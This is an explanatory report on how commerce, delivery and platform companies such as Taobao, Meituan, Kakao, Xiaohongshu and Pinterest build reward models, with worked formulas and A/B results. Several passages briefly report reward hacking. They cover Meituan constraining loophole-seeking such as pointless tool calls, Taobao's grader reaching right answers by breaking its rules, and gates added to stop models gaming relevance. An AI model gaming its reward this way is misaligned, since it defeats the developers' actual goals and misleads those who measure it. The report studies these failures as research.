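# How Commerce, Delivery and Platform Companies Build and Share Reward Models

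## Reward models and the companies that build them outside the frontier labs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares the outputs of another model, called the policy model or policy, so that training can push the policy towards better outputs. The policy might be a chatbot or a shopping assistant. Developers need reward models because they cannot write a formula for much of what they want from a language model. A programmer can write a test for whether a sum is right, but not for whether an apology to an angry customer is tactful. People can usually tell which of two apologies is better, though, so developers can train a reward model on many such judgements and then use it millions of times.

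*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the best-known early recipe for training language models with a reward model. The researchers collected labellers' choices between outputs, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and used its score as the reward while fine-tuning GPT-3. Reward models have since spread beyond the frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that develop and sell the most capable general models. Online marketplaces, delivery services and content platforms now build them for their own products, and some publish them for download.

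### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same request and a label marking which is better. Suppose a shopper asks for waterproof boots under 300 yuan. One response recommends boots at 280 yuan, the other recommends boots at 450, and an annotator marks the first response as better. The label could also come from an expert, another AI model or an automatic check.

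A scalar reward model reads a request and a response and outputs one number. To build one, engineers typically take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a score. They then need a rule that connects scores to labels. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. With strengths written as exponentials of the scores a and b, the formula becomes:

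P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose the model gives the 280-yuan answer a score of 2.0 and the 450-yuan answer 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the cheaper boots is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual label, here 0.31. With a gap of 3 points instead of 1, the prediction rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. If the scores were one point apart in the wrong order, the model would give the actual label a probability of only 27%, and the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs, so the pairs it still misorders affect the adjustment most, and those it already separates well have little effect.

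The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself and is not comparable with a 2.0 from another reward model. Nor are scores comparable between requests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, notes that the predicted preferences stay the same if every response to one request gets the same bonus. The work also warns against reading too much into the single number. Bradley–Terry is a convenient local approximation, and the score reflects whatever the annotator or feedback system attended to in the particular responses it saw. If the labels come from a purchase log or a service manual, the score reflects the standard of "better" implicit in that source.

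A trained reward model can be used to select fine-tuning data, supply the reward while the policy trains, and rank candidate answers while a user waits (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, 2025). Engineers can also use such rankings to choose between reward models. Kakao, the South Korean company behind the KakaoTalk messenger, had a policy generate several responses to each request. For each candidate reward model, it took the responses ranked highest, and it kept the reward model whose selections a separate benchmark judge rated best (*Kanana*, 2025).

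### Written judgements and fixed checks

A generative reward model writes out a judgement before it gives a score or a preference. Any capable language model can do this when prompted to act as a judge, but companies can also train one for the purpose. The judgement often follows a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted.

*E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model for shopping agents at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall marketplaces. For each request, the model writes a rubric whose weights add up to 1, scores both candidate responses on every criterion, gives reasons and cites evidence. Each score is then multiplied by its weight, and the response with the larger total is preferred. In the boots example, the rubric might give price a weight of 0.5, waterproofing 0.3 and style 0.2. A response scoring 9, 8 and 5 totals 7.9 and beats one scoring 2, 9 and 8, which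 totals 5.3. A reader can see from the scores and weights that price decided the result, whereas a scalar model would have given only the two totals.

Some tasks can be scored without learned judgement by using a verifier, a program or model that checks an output against a known answer, format or rule. It might check whether a calculation matches the solution or whether code passes its tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that verification establishes whether an answer is correct, but not what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style or length. Rubrics extend the approach to open-ended tasks, but they depend heavily on the model that applies them. Shopping tasks are mostly open-ended. Sun and colleagues argue that shopping lacks the clear checks of mathematics and coding because the right answer depends on what the user wants at that moment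 and on scattered product evidence.

### From reward to policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model or verifier scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which normally needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not need that network. GRPO samples several responses to the same request and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

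The version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a verifier scores one of four answers 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives the policy no reward signal. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. GRPO can also train a judge, and Sun and colleagues use it to train E-GenRM itself.

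Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes a shorter route and trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward, the best policy that stays close to the reference model has a known mathematical form. Turn that form around and the reward can be read off the policy:

reward = β × log(policy's probability of the response / reference model's probability of it) + a term that depends only on the request

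Here β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so the last term cancels. This leaves the loss from the boots example, with log-probability ratios in place of scores, which ordinary gradient training can minimise directly. In the original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the method matched or beat existing reinforcement-learning methods with almost no tuning. The paper left open how well such a policy performs on unfamiliar requests compared with one trained on an explicit reward. Zhong and colleagues add that the rewards implicit in DPO-style policies are generally worse than explicit reward models at judging responses.

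Kakao's team first ran DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. They then generated new responses with the improved policy, scored them with the Bradley–Terry reward model, and used the results for further rounds of DPO. They kept the reference model fixed throughout because updating it made the responses undesirably long.

In all of these methods, the reward is a proxy for what the developer wants, so a policy trained to raise it may find ways to do so that don't advance the developer's actual goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, 杨 (2026) reports in *LongCat‑2.5 正式开源* that the delivery company Meituan had to add constraints to the training of its latest model to suppress loophole-seeking such as repetitive thinking and pointless tool calls.

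### The companies and what they sell

Eight businesses supply most of the cases that follow. Five of them are Chinese.

| Company | What it sells |
|---|---|
| Taobao and Tmall (Alibaba, China) | Online marketplaces; merchants pay for advertising and commissions |
| Meituan (China) | Food delivery, restaurant and hotel bookings and other local services |
| Kuaishou (China) | Short video and livestreams, with income from advertising, virtual gifts and shopping |
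| Xiaohongshu (China) | A lifestyle-sharing app, with income from advertising and shopping |
| Kunlun Tech (China), parent of Skywork | Internet products including the Opera browser, advertising and entertainment apps |
| Shopee (Singapore) | Online marketplaces in Southeast Asia, Taiwan and Brazil |
| Kakao (South Korea) | The KakaoTalk messenger, with advertising, commerce, payments and content around it |
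| Pinterest (United States) | Advertising on a service for finding and saving images |

In this report, an applied lab is a research team in a company that earns most of its income from commerce, delivery, advertising, content or similar services, and not from selling frontier models. Income can't be the only criterion, because Google earns most of its income from advertising and Google DeepMind is clearly a frontier lab. The definition therefore also considers the company's position in the field, which takes some judgement for several of the eight.

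Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall teams build models to help people shop, while its Qwen team develops general-purpose models that compete with those of the leading AI developers. It therefore makes sense to classify the work by team, so E-GenRM counts as applied-lab work and Qwen does not, though Alibaba owns both. Kunlun is also hard to classify as a company, since its Skywork unit publishes general models and reward models that aren't tied to a shop. You can't always infer what a company's reward model is for from its main business. Kakao's serves a general Korean and English chatbot. The company trained Kanana from scratch in sizes up to 32.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using no pre-training data from its own products or services.

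Meituan is the hardest of these companies to classify. Its main business is takeaway meals and local services, and its chief executive, Wang Xing, describes its models as support for that business. Yet in July 2026 it open-sourced LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, for free commercial use. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that the model was trained on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made processors. According to the model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, about 48 billion of the parameters are active for each token, or fragment of text. The card lists a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software projects, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

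LongCat-2.5 followed on 2 November 2026. It is the same size as its predecessor, with stronger image understanding and more training on long tasks for AI agents, according to TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026). On the evening of 9 November, Meituan released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and further training without extra permission (东方财富网, *LongCat-2.5开源*, 2026). In *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*, published in the Beijing News, 秦 (2026) places the model's results on many benchmarks between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. On Terminal Bench v4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 38.5, above GPT-5.6 Sol and below Opus 5, according to 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026). It beat both models on a test of general agent tasks that bears the LongCat name.

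A company that can train and give away a model like that is not technically small or backward, so "outside the frontier" describes its business and position better than the size of its models.

### The limits of the published record

Almost everything known about these reward models comes from the companies themselves, through papers, model cards and open releases of model weights, preference data or benchmarks. Companies have more reason to write up a reward that worked than one that annoyed customers or lost money, so the record probably leans towards successes. They may also never publish a method that gives them an edge. A paper that doesn't mention safety testing may come from a team that did none, or from one that kept it private.

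Even the detailed papers rest on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Sun and colleagues built their training data from more than 120 types of user behaviour recorded in the shopping app over a month, and they also drew their benchmark from real shopping behaviour. Their strongest practical evidence is a 14-day A/B test, in which randomly chosen live users got the new system and the rest kept the old one. The rate of effective shopping assistance rose by 1.39 percentage points and user satisfaction by 2.33. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because real shoppers used the new system, but only Alibaba can run a test on Taobao's users, and Alibaba decides what counts as effective assistance.

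Open releases give outsiders limited help in studying reward models. Meituan measured most of the scores on the LongCat-2.0 model card in-house. Others can download the weights and repeat the public benchmarks, but they cannot tell from the weights which rewards shaped the model or which ones the engineers tried and dropped. Kakao released only its 2.1-billion-parameter models, in base, instruction-following and embedding versions. It did not release the reward model that helped train Kanana, so readers can learn how Kakao built it but cannot run it to compare two answers.

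## Deciding what the reward should measure

Before a team can label a preference pair or write a rubric, someone must decide what makes one output better than another. At a shopping or delivery company, that decision usually starts with the business. On Meituan's earnings call of 28 August 2026, Wang Xing told investors that the company would not become a "token factory", as 秦 reports. Its models and AI products would support the main business by improving the experience of users and merchants and making the company more efficient. On the next call, on 27 November, he said he expects AI to make research, customer service and operations more efficient and recommendations more accurate, according to 快科技's *微信AI要接上美团的商家和配送？* (2026). Return on investment will guide the spending, which a senior executive has put at more than 10 billion yuan a year (第四波's *美团每年砸百亿做AI，王兴不想只做外卖生意* (2026)).

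Meituan has given other motives too. 陆 (2026), in *美团LongCat-2.0宣布开源，王兴称AI是“必答题*, reports that Wang told shareholders AI was a question every company had to answer. In March he had called the company's AI strategy offence, not defence. 李 (2026), in *国产卡万亿参数模型发布背后，美团的 AI 人才决心*, writes that fit with the existing business was never the only starting point. Since 2023 the LongCat team's highest goal has been to reach the frontier of model capability, and its long-term goal is artificial general intelligence. The article draws on the team's recruiters and promotes a hiring programme for top graduates, so it stresses ambition. It also says the LongCat team has abolished performance targets. Teams that run search and advertising work much more closely to metrics.

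A company can't train a model directly on a goal like "support the main business", so it first picks a business metric, such as orders or revenue. Engineers then find a signal, such as a click, that they can attach to a single output and turn into a reward. Each step can leave out part of what the company wants, and even the metric is only a proxy. In one of Meituan's own demonstrations of LongCat-2.5, the model analysed a brand's sales channels and found that gross merchandise value (GMV, the total value of goods sold) had grown by 23.2% while channel profit had fallen by 1.7%, according to 秦. A reward based on GMV alone would have counted that as a success.

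### Relevance as a rulebook

The most basic goal of a shopping search engine is to show products that match the query. *TaoSR-AGRL* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Taobao trains a language model to grade how well each product matches, as Excellent, Related, Mismatch or Irrelevant. The model grades the product's category and attributes separately, and the lower grade becomes the overall grade.

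"Relevance" here means agreement with Taobao's rulebook as its professional annotators apply it, and the grading rules are quite specific. Dried cranberries are an Excellent match for "cranberry", but dried sugared tangerines are only Related to "sugared tangerine". Cashmere clothing must be more than 50% cashmere to count as Excellent, while chiffon clothing can contain any amount of chiffon.

If the reward depends only on the final grade, the model can get full marks for faulty reasoning. Suppose a product's category is a Mismatch and its attributes are Related, so the overall grade is Mismatch. A model that wrongly calls the attributes Excellent still arrives at Mismatch. The Taobao team therefore splits the reward:

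reward = gate × (0.4 × category + 0.4 × attributes + 0.2 × reasoning)

The gate is 1 if the final grade and the format are both correct, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning term measures whether each step follows the rules and whether the conclusion agrees with the grade the model first gave. In the example, the model would earn 0.6 instead of 1. When the model's attempts at a query earn 0.1 or less on average, the training system gives it hints about the parts it gets wrong and has it try again.

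On a test set that resembles live traffic, the trained model reached 74.28% accuracy, compared with 73.83% for ordinary GRPO. It improved more at recognising irrelevant products, where its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 45.4 to 52.8. The team also trained a version without the reasoning term. Accuracy barely changed, at 74.02%, but the share of grades that followed from the model's own category and attribute judgements fell from 87.25% to 79.84%. The team takes this as evidence of reward hacking, since the model was reaching right answers by breaking the rules. However, the model writes its grade before its explanation, so it could score well on consistency by fitting explanations to grades it had reached without applying the rules.

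Human reviewers then compared live search results for 2,000 queries and preferred the new system's by a net margin of 7.11%. Yet its first deployment slightly reduced orders and GMV. The engineers traced the loss to an earlier stage of the search system, which was retrieving products that matched the query well but sold slowly. They left the relevance reward unchanged and added personalised retrieval and a ranking step that weighed commercial potential alongside relevance. In a four-day A/B test of the revised system on 4% of traffic, product-page views rose by 3.89% and GMV by 0.34%, while orders fell by 0.72%. The paper describes this as no material loss but gives no significance levels.

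### Putting a price on clicks and orders

Advertising teams can reward outcomes closer to revenue, such as orders and clicks. Taobao Shangou, Alibaba's instant-delivery service, sells merchants advertising in its search results. *TS-GEAR* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that proposes merchants for those places. A proposed merchant earns 5 points if it matches an order in the behaviour logs, 1 for a click and 0.1 if it appears among ads with a high click-through rate (the share of viewings that lead to a click). The team chose these weights to reflect its view that an order is worth far more than a click, and did not fit them to data.

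Earlier methods scored each merchant alone, which encourages near-duplicates. A search for "beef" can fill up with shops from one grocery chain, each reasonable by itself, and crowd out a noodle shop. TS-GEAR scores each proposal by how much the set's total would drop without it. Suppose the model proposes merchant A twice, B once and C once, and the logs show clicks on A and B and an order from B. A is then worth 1 point, B is worth 6 and C is worth 0. Scored alone, each copy of A would earn 1 point. The set is worth 7, because A counts only once. Removing one copy of A leaves the total at 7, so neither copy earns anything. Removing B lowers the total to 1, so B earns 6.

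In offline tests, ordinary GRPO found 3.3% more of the merchants users had ordered from than the model did before reinforcement learning, but 0.6% fewer of those they had clicked. The set-based reward raised the two figures by 4.9% and 1.8%. But if every proposal in a group is the same merchant, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all the credits are zero and the reward doesn't push the model to diversify.

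In a seven-day A/B test on 20% of traffic, ad revenue rose by 4.2%, ad impressions by 3.8% and what the paper calls ad efficiency by 0.4%. The gains in impressions and efficiency together account almost exactly for the gain in revenue, so nearly all the extra revenue seems to have come from showing more ads. The test compared the search system with and without all of TS-GEAR, including its new way of handling location, so it can't show how much the reward contributed. The team reports no measure of user satisfaction.

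Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the system may disadvantage some merchants and couriers. It favours nearby merchants that have sold well before, so new ones have to spend more on advertising to be seen as often, and extra orders add to couriers' workload at peak hours. The reward doesn't account for these effects. Tong and colleagues recommend addressing them outside the reward, with minimum exposure for merchants and caps on advertising. They also plan to add rewards for relevance and for incrementality, which usually means sales that would not have happened without the ad.

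Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-D2Q*, combine relevance and sales in one reward. They work at Alibaba's international commerce group, which runs AliExpress. Search there depends heavily on exact keywords, so a shirt listed as "man shirt 2025" may not appear when someone searches by colour or sleeve length. Their model reads a product's title and photograph and writes likely searches, whose words the search engine then attaches to the product. The reward has three parts:

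- The semantic part is a relevance score from a model trained on 3.5 million human-annotated pairs of queries and products.
- The commercial part multiplies the search traffic of each new word by its conversion rate, the share of views that end in a purchase.
- The visual part is a bonus for adding a word from a list of visible attributes for that category, such as colours and necklines.

A gate sets the whole reward to zero if the query is a poor match or adds no useful words. Without it, the model could increase its reward by attaching popular but irrelevant searches to everything.

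If "casual" brings 100,000 views in the dress category and 2% of them end in a purchase, its raw value is 2,000. A rarer word with 1,000 views and a 5% conversion rate has a raw value of 50, even though the people who use it are more likely to buy. The reward uses logarithms, which shrink the gap to about 7.6 against 3.9, but it still favours words that many people already search for. The visual bonus is cruder, because its formula checks the word against the list, not the photograph. "Red" would earn the bonus for a blue dress unless the gate or the semantic score, which uses the image, blocked it.

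Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the relevance of the generated queries only from 74.57% to 74.96%. Most of the relevance had come from the earlier training on images. The average commercial score rose from 0.969 to 0.981, but the team warns that this measure is closely related to the reward.

In a 21-day A/B test in June 2025, GMV rose by 3.38% and the number of paid orders by 2.27%. Only the order count and the conversion rate, which rose by 0.53%, passed the platform's 95% confidence check. After the full launch, engineers switched the system off for a small group of users for 14 days, and paid orders in that group fell by 1.74%. These results are fairly good evidence that the system as a whole increases sales, but weaker evidence about the particular commercial reward, because the word values in the paper come from logs from August to November 2025, after the A/B test had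 ended.

### Usefulness behind a gate

A content platform may have no purchases to count. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SearchLLM, which writes answers to searches on Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. The researchers come from Xiaohongshu, the University of Science and Technology of China and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). SearchLLM's reward is the product of two scores. The first covers minimum standards, with nine checks on factual grounding, basic quality, format and length. The second is a weighted average of qualities that make an answer useful, such as addressing the question, putting the main point first and avoiding repetition.

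The multiplication is meant to stop the model from offsetting a false claim with a pleasant style, but the gate is softer than Taobao's. The minimum-standards score is a geometric mean, with a small constant of 0.01 that keeps a single zero from reducing the whole reward to zero. If all nine checks enter the formula separately, an answer that completely fails one and passes eight keeps about 60% of its usefulness score. A perfectly useful answer with one such failure would therefore get about 0.60, more than an answer that passes every check but has a usefulness of 0.55. The gate still did better than adding up all the scores, raising the factual-grounding score from 0.971 to 0.984 according to the team's own judges. Although the paper describes this layer as a guarantee of safety, none of the nine checks looks specifically for harmful or illegal content.

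The "searcher preferences" in the title also come mostly from expert annotators. One group rated answers as an ordinary reader would see them, and another also saw the judge's reasoning and evidence. Senior experts settled disagreements between the groups. The finished reward system matched expert judgments on about 86% of answer pairs, compared with 71% for a generative reward model.

The A/B test brought in actual searchers and gave each version 10% of traffic. The rate of "valid consumption", which Wu and colleagues define as staying on the answer for more than five seconds, rose by 1.03%, and the rate at which people immediately rephrased their search fell by 2.81%. Users may stay that long because the answer interests them or because it is hard to follow, and a good one-line answer takes less than five seconds to read. The fall in rephrased searches is better evidence, although some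 people who don't search again have given up.

### Taking the user out of the reward

All of these designs mix several goals, and their live results rarely show what each one contributed. Pinterest ran a more direct test, described by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*. The policy in this case isn't a language model. For each ad request, it sets the weights that the ranking system gives to clicks, purchases and other outcomes, which a leadership team used to set by hand. Its reward is:

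reward = estimated revenue + α × P(click) + β × P(click lasting over 30 seconds) + γ × P(conversion)

P is a probability predicted by Pinterest's existing models, and a conversion is an action such as a purchase or sign-up. For click and conversion campaigns, estimated revenue is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability of the action the advertiser pays for. For impression campaigns, where advertisers pay to have their ads seen, it is just the bid. The team calls the other three terms together user value.

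In the full version, α, β and γ are 1.0, 0.5 and 0 for click campaigns and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for conversion campaigns. All three are zero for impression campaigns. The team then changed the reward and ran more live tests. The table shows how results for users who received each version differed from results under the hand-tuned system.

| Campaigns | Reward | Revenue | Impressions | Click-through rate | 30-second clicks | Conversion rate |
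|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Full version | −0.16% | −0.08% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| All | Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.64% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| All | Revenue plus the same click terms for every campaign | −1.29% | −1.04% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |
| Impression | Same click terms for every campaign | −1.43% | −2.41% | +15.87% | +15.24% | n/a |
| Impression | Scaled-up revenue, no user value | +0.21% | +0.33% | +0.97% | −1.17% | n/a |
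| Conversion | Before the conversion-only change | +1.20% | −2.16% | +10.11% | +6.05% | −1.09% |
| Conversion | Conversion as the only user-value term | +0.17% | −0.35% | +8.28% | +5.14% | +0.28% |

Dropping user value from the reward greatly reduced engagement at Pinterest. The change in click-through rate was more than 10 percentage points worse than with the full version, and the change in conversion rate was about 7.5 points worse. The effect on revenue is less clear. Revenue changed by +0.23% with the revenue-only reward and by −0.16% with the full version. The paper marks statistical significance only for the full version, whose revenue change was not significant. The revenue-only change is barely larger in size and may also be noise.

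Rewarding clicks equally in every campaign produced the most clicks but reduced revenue by 1.29%. It worked especially badly for impression campaigns, whose ads were seen 2.41% less often. Removing user value from the reward in those campaigns fixed this but lost nearly all the extra clicks. In conversion campaigns, rewarding only conversions turned a 1.09% fall in the conversion rate into a small rise but eliminated most of the revenue gain.

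The team describes the result as a trade-off between revenue and user satisfaction, which it measures by whether users click on ads and stay on the advertiser's page. The team didn't ask users whether they were glad they had clicked, and the paper doesn't report whether they came back to Pinterest more or less often. The reward also measures only the immediate result of each request, so an ad that earns money today but slowly drives people away would count as a success. Yang and colleagues leave longer-term effects to future work.

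### Goals, signals and gaps

The table lists the main goals with the signals used to measure them. It includes cost, which matters most in customer service, where a model may have to stay within a compensation budget.

| Goal | Signal | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Grades under Taobao's rulebook | Orders fell slightly when better-graded results first went live |
| Conversion | Search traffic × conversion rate of each new word at AliExpress | Past demand favours words that are already popular |
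| Revenue | Weighted orders and clicks at Taobao Shangou; bids and predicted actions at Pinterest | Revenue can rise because people see more ads |
| Satisfaction | Expert ratings and reading time at Xiaohongshu; ad clicks at Pinterest | People may read or click and still be disappointed |
| Cost | Compensation paid to customers | Spending also falls when customers with fair claims get too little |
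| Compliance | Factual and format checks at Xiaohongshu; filters for prohibited terms at AliExpress | A soft gate can let a failed answer beat a sound one, and a filter catches only what is on its list |

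## Turning shopping behaviour into preference labels

It is easy to link a click or an order to a merchant or a search word, but harder to link one to a piece of advice. When a shopping assistant explains how three coffee grinders differ, the shopper may buy one two days later, but the log doesn't show whether the explanation was good. To train a reward model for such an assistant, a company needs pairs of whole responses and a way to label which response in each pair is better.

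Sun and colleagues, the Taobao and Tmall team that built E-GenRM, took behaviour from the whole app, where people also search, filter, compare and buy without an assistant, and rewrote it as conversation. They argue that the assistant's own conversations are too narrow a source, because shoppers learn what the assistant can do and adapt their requests accordingly. A reward model trained on those conversations would learn mostly from familiar tasks and known failures.

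### Working back from the purchase

The team grouped a month of recorded behaviour into shopping tasks. Each task has one consistent aim and ends in a purchase. The average task spans 3.8 sessions and contains 162 events.

A language model then translates the events into dialogue. The shopper's actions become requests, so if a shopper compared three grinders, the shopper in the dialogue asks how the three differ. The app's responses become earlier replies from the assistant, and searches and filters become calls to the assistant's tools. The team uses 126 types of behaviour as context and turns 18 into decision steps, the points at which an assistant would have to respond. The average task yields 4.6 decision steps.

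The context for each decision step contains only what had happened by then. The team stores later events and the purchase separately and uses them to make the label. A language model writes one response that fits what the shopper did next, then a second version with a single deliberate flaw. The flaw might be ignoring a preference the shopper had shown, contradicting a product fact, or recommending something when the assistant should have asked a question. For the grinders, the better response explains the differences and slightly favours the one the shopper later bought.

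At the final recommendation, each pair consists of the product the shopper bought and an alternative they considered at the same time. The two products are from the same narrow category but differ in some visible way. The team drops tasks in which the shopper bought both.

E-commerce annotators reviewed 500 randomly chosen steps and approved 94.2% of the translations and labels. They could check the dialogue only against the log, not against what the shopper had been thinking. The planted flaws may also make some pairs easier to judge than the choices a working assistant faces, where two answers can differ in many small ways at once.

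### How the weights decide

A preference label gives the better response without the reason. To supply reasons, the team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol act as a teacher and write a full rubric-based judgement for each decision step. The total for response A is:

total(A) = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + w_K × a_K

Here w₁ to w_K are the weights and a₁ to a_K are A's scores. Suppose a shopper has narrowed the choice to two grinders:

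| Criterion | Grinder A | Grinder B | Weights if noise matters most | Weights if price matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Quietness | 9 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ease of cleaning | 7 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the first set of weights, A wins by 7.4 to 6.3. With the second, B wins by 7.3 to 6.6, although the individual scores are the same. If the weight on cleaning stays at 0.2, the result flips once the weight on price passes about 0.42.

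A judge can get every product fact right and still choose the wrong grinder, because the right choice depends on how much the shopper cares about noise. The team infers this from the shopper's history. Someone who keeps returning to reviews about noise probably wants a quiet machine.

The team then keeps the teacher's judgement only if the shopper's history supports its criteria, its facts are right and its conclusion matches the label. If the shopper bought A, the team discards a judgement that puts most weight on price and keeps one that puts most weight on quietness. That's sensible if the shopper bought A because it was quiet. But if they bought it because B couldn't arrive before the weekend, E-GenRM learns a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

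### Three rounds of training

The team trained two versions of E-GenRM, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. In the first round, the model learned to reproduce 4,492 of the teacher's filtered judgements word by word, from the rubric to the final scores.

The second round used GRPO on 1,503 decision steps from other users. The model saw the context and the two responses, wrote four judgements of its own and earned a reward for each:

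reward = outcome + 0.25 × factual support

The outcome part rewards choosing the labelled response. For the factual part, a verifier checks the judgement's claims about each response under each criterion, scoring them 1 if supported, 0.5 if partly supported and 0 if unsupported. It averages the two responses' scores for each criterion, then averages across criteria. In the grinder example, suppose the claims about A score 1, 0.5 and 1 on the three criteria, and those about B score 1, 0 and 1. The criterion averages are 1, 0.25 and 1, so factual support is 0.75. If a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the total reward is 1.19 for choosing the labelled grinder and 0.19 for choosing the other.

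With these numbers, matching the purchase counts for much more than making supported claims. A judgement that picks the labelled grinder but makes no supported claims scores 1, while one that picks the other grinder and supports all its claims scores 0.25.

GPT-5.6-Sol was also the fact verifier. If it misreads a kind of product specification, it can pass the mistake to the trained model in the first round and mark it correct in the second. The team limited this risk by giving no credit to claims that cite evidence missing from the input, and by checking numerical comparisons directly against the structured data where possible. The preference labels also give the model a signal that doesn't come from the verifier. But Sun and colleagues don't report how often the verifier was right, and they didn't try a different one.

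The third round concentrated on pairs in which both responses meet everything the shopper asked for and only personal taste separates them. To find them, the team looked for pairs on which about half of the teacher's judgements disagreed with the label, and for pairs with nearly equal totals. It found 135 and mixed them with ordinary examples to make a set of 747. This method can't distinguish pairs that depend on a subtle preference from pairs with a bad label, which can occur when the shopper bought the product for a reason not recorded in the log.

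The table shows what happened on the team's benchmark when it removed parts of the training for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Round | Full version | With a part removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the teacher | 68.63% | 63.27% with labels but no written judgements |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.19% | 70.51% with more imitation instead; 70.24% without factual support; 54.16% without the outcome reward |
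| Close calls | 78.82% | 73.73% with ordinary examples only |

The written judgements and the close calls each added about 5 points to accuracy. Factual support added 3 points, or 11 of the benchmark's 373 decisions, so its effect is uncertain. Removing the outcome reward lowered accuracy by 19 points, which suggests that making well-supported claims about products does little by itself to teach a model which product a shopper will prefer.

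With the close calls, accuracy rose, but the model's rubrics covered fewer of the teacher's reference criteria, and the average overlap in wording fell by 6.27 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model was exploring criteria the teacher had missed. It may also have become better at choosing but worse at explaining its choices. The measure compares only words, so it can't show which explanation is right. The question matters because this model's main advantage over a scalar one is that people can read its reasons.

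### Looking things up

Some decisions turn on facts that aren't in the conversation, such as whether a part fits a certain machine. The team trained a separate extension that can search a product encyclopedia and customer reviews before judging. To teach it when to search, the teacher judged each task twice, once with the original context and once with the extra facts. If the extra facts supplied something decisive that the context lacked, the team marked the task as needing a search. The extension then adds a third part to the reward:

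- +1 if the task needs a search, the model searches and its final choice is right
- −1 if it skips a search it needs or makes one it doesn't need
- 0 if it makes a needed search but still chooses wrongly, or correctly leaves the tools alone

This training cut the share of cases in which the 27-billion-parameter model searched from 95.84% to 22.12% and raised its accuracy from 86.33% to 87.40%. The accuracy gain is four decisions out of 373, so the main benefit is fewer searches. The untrained version got two more decisions right in the hardest group, which had 55.

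### Agreement with experts

E-GenRM-Bench, the team's benchmark, has 373 decision steps from 231 users whose data the team did not use in training. Two e-commerce experts judged each pair of responses independently, a third settled disagreements, and the team left out ties. A model's answer counts as correct only if it picks the right response in both orders.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct out of 373 |
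|---|---|---|
| E-GenRM, 27 billion parameters, with retrieval | 87.40% | 326 |
| E-GenRM, 27 billion parameters | 82.57% | 308 |
| Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash with a fixed shopping rubric | 80.43% | 300 |
| E-GenRM, 9 billion parameters | 78.82% | 294 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 76.94% | 287 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with a fixed shopping rubric | 75.07% | 280 |
| Scalar model trained on the same shopping pairs, 27 billion parameters | 66.22% | 247 |

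The abstract gives the 87.40% figure and a lead of 6.97 points over the best competitor. That lead compares a model with retrieval to a prompted model without it. When the first model doesn't use retrieval, its lead is 2.14 points, or eight decisions.

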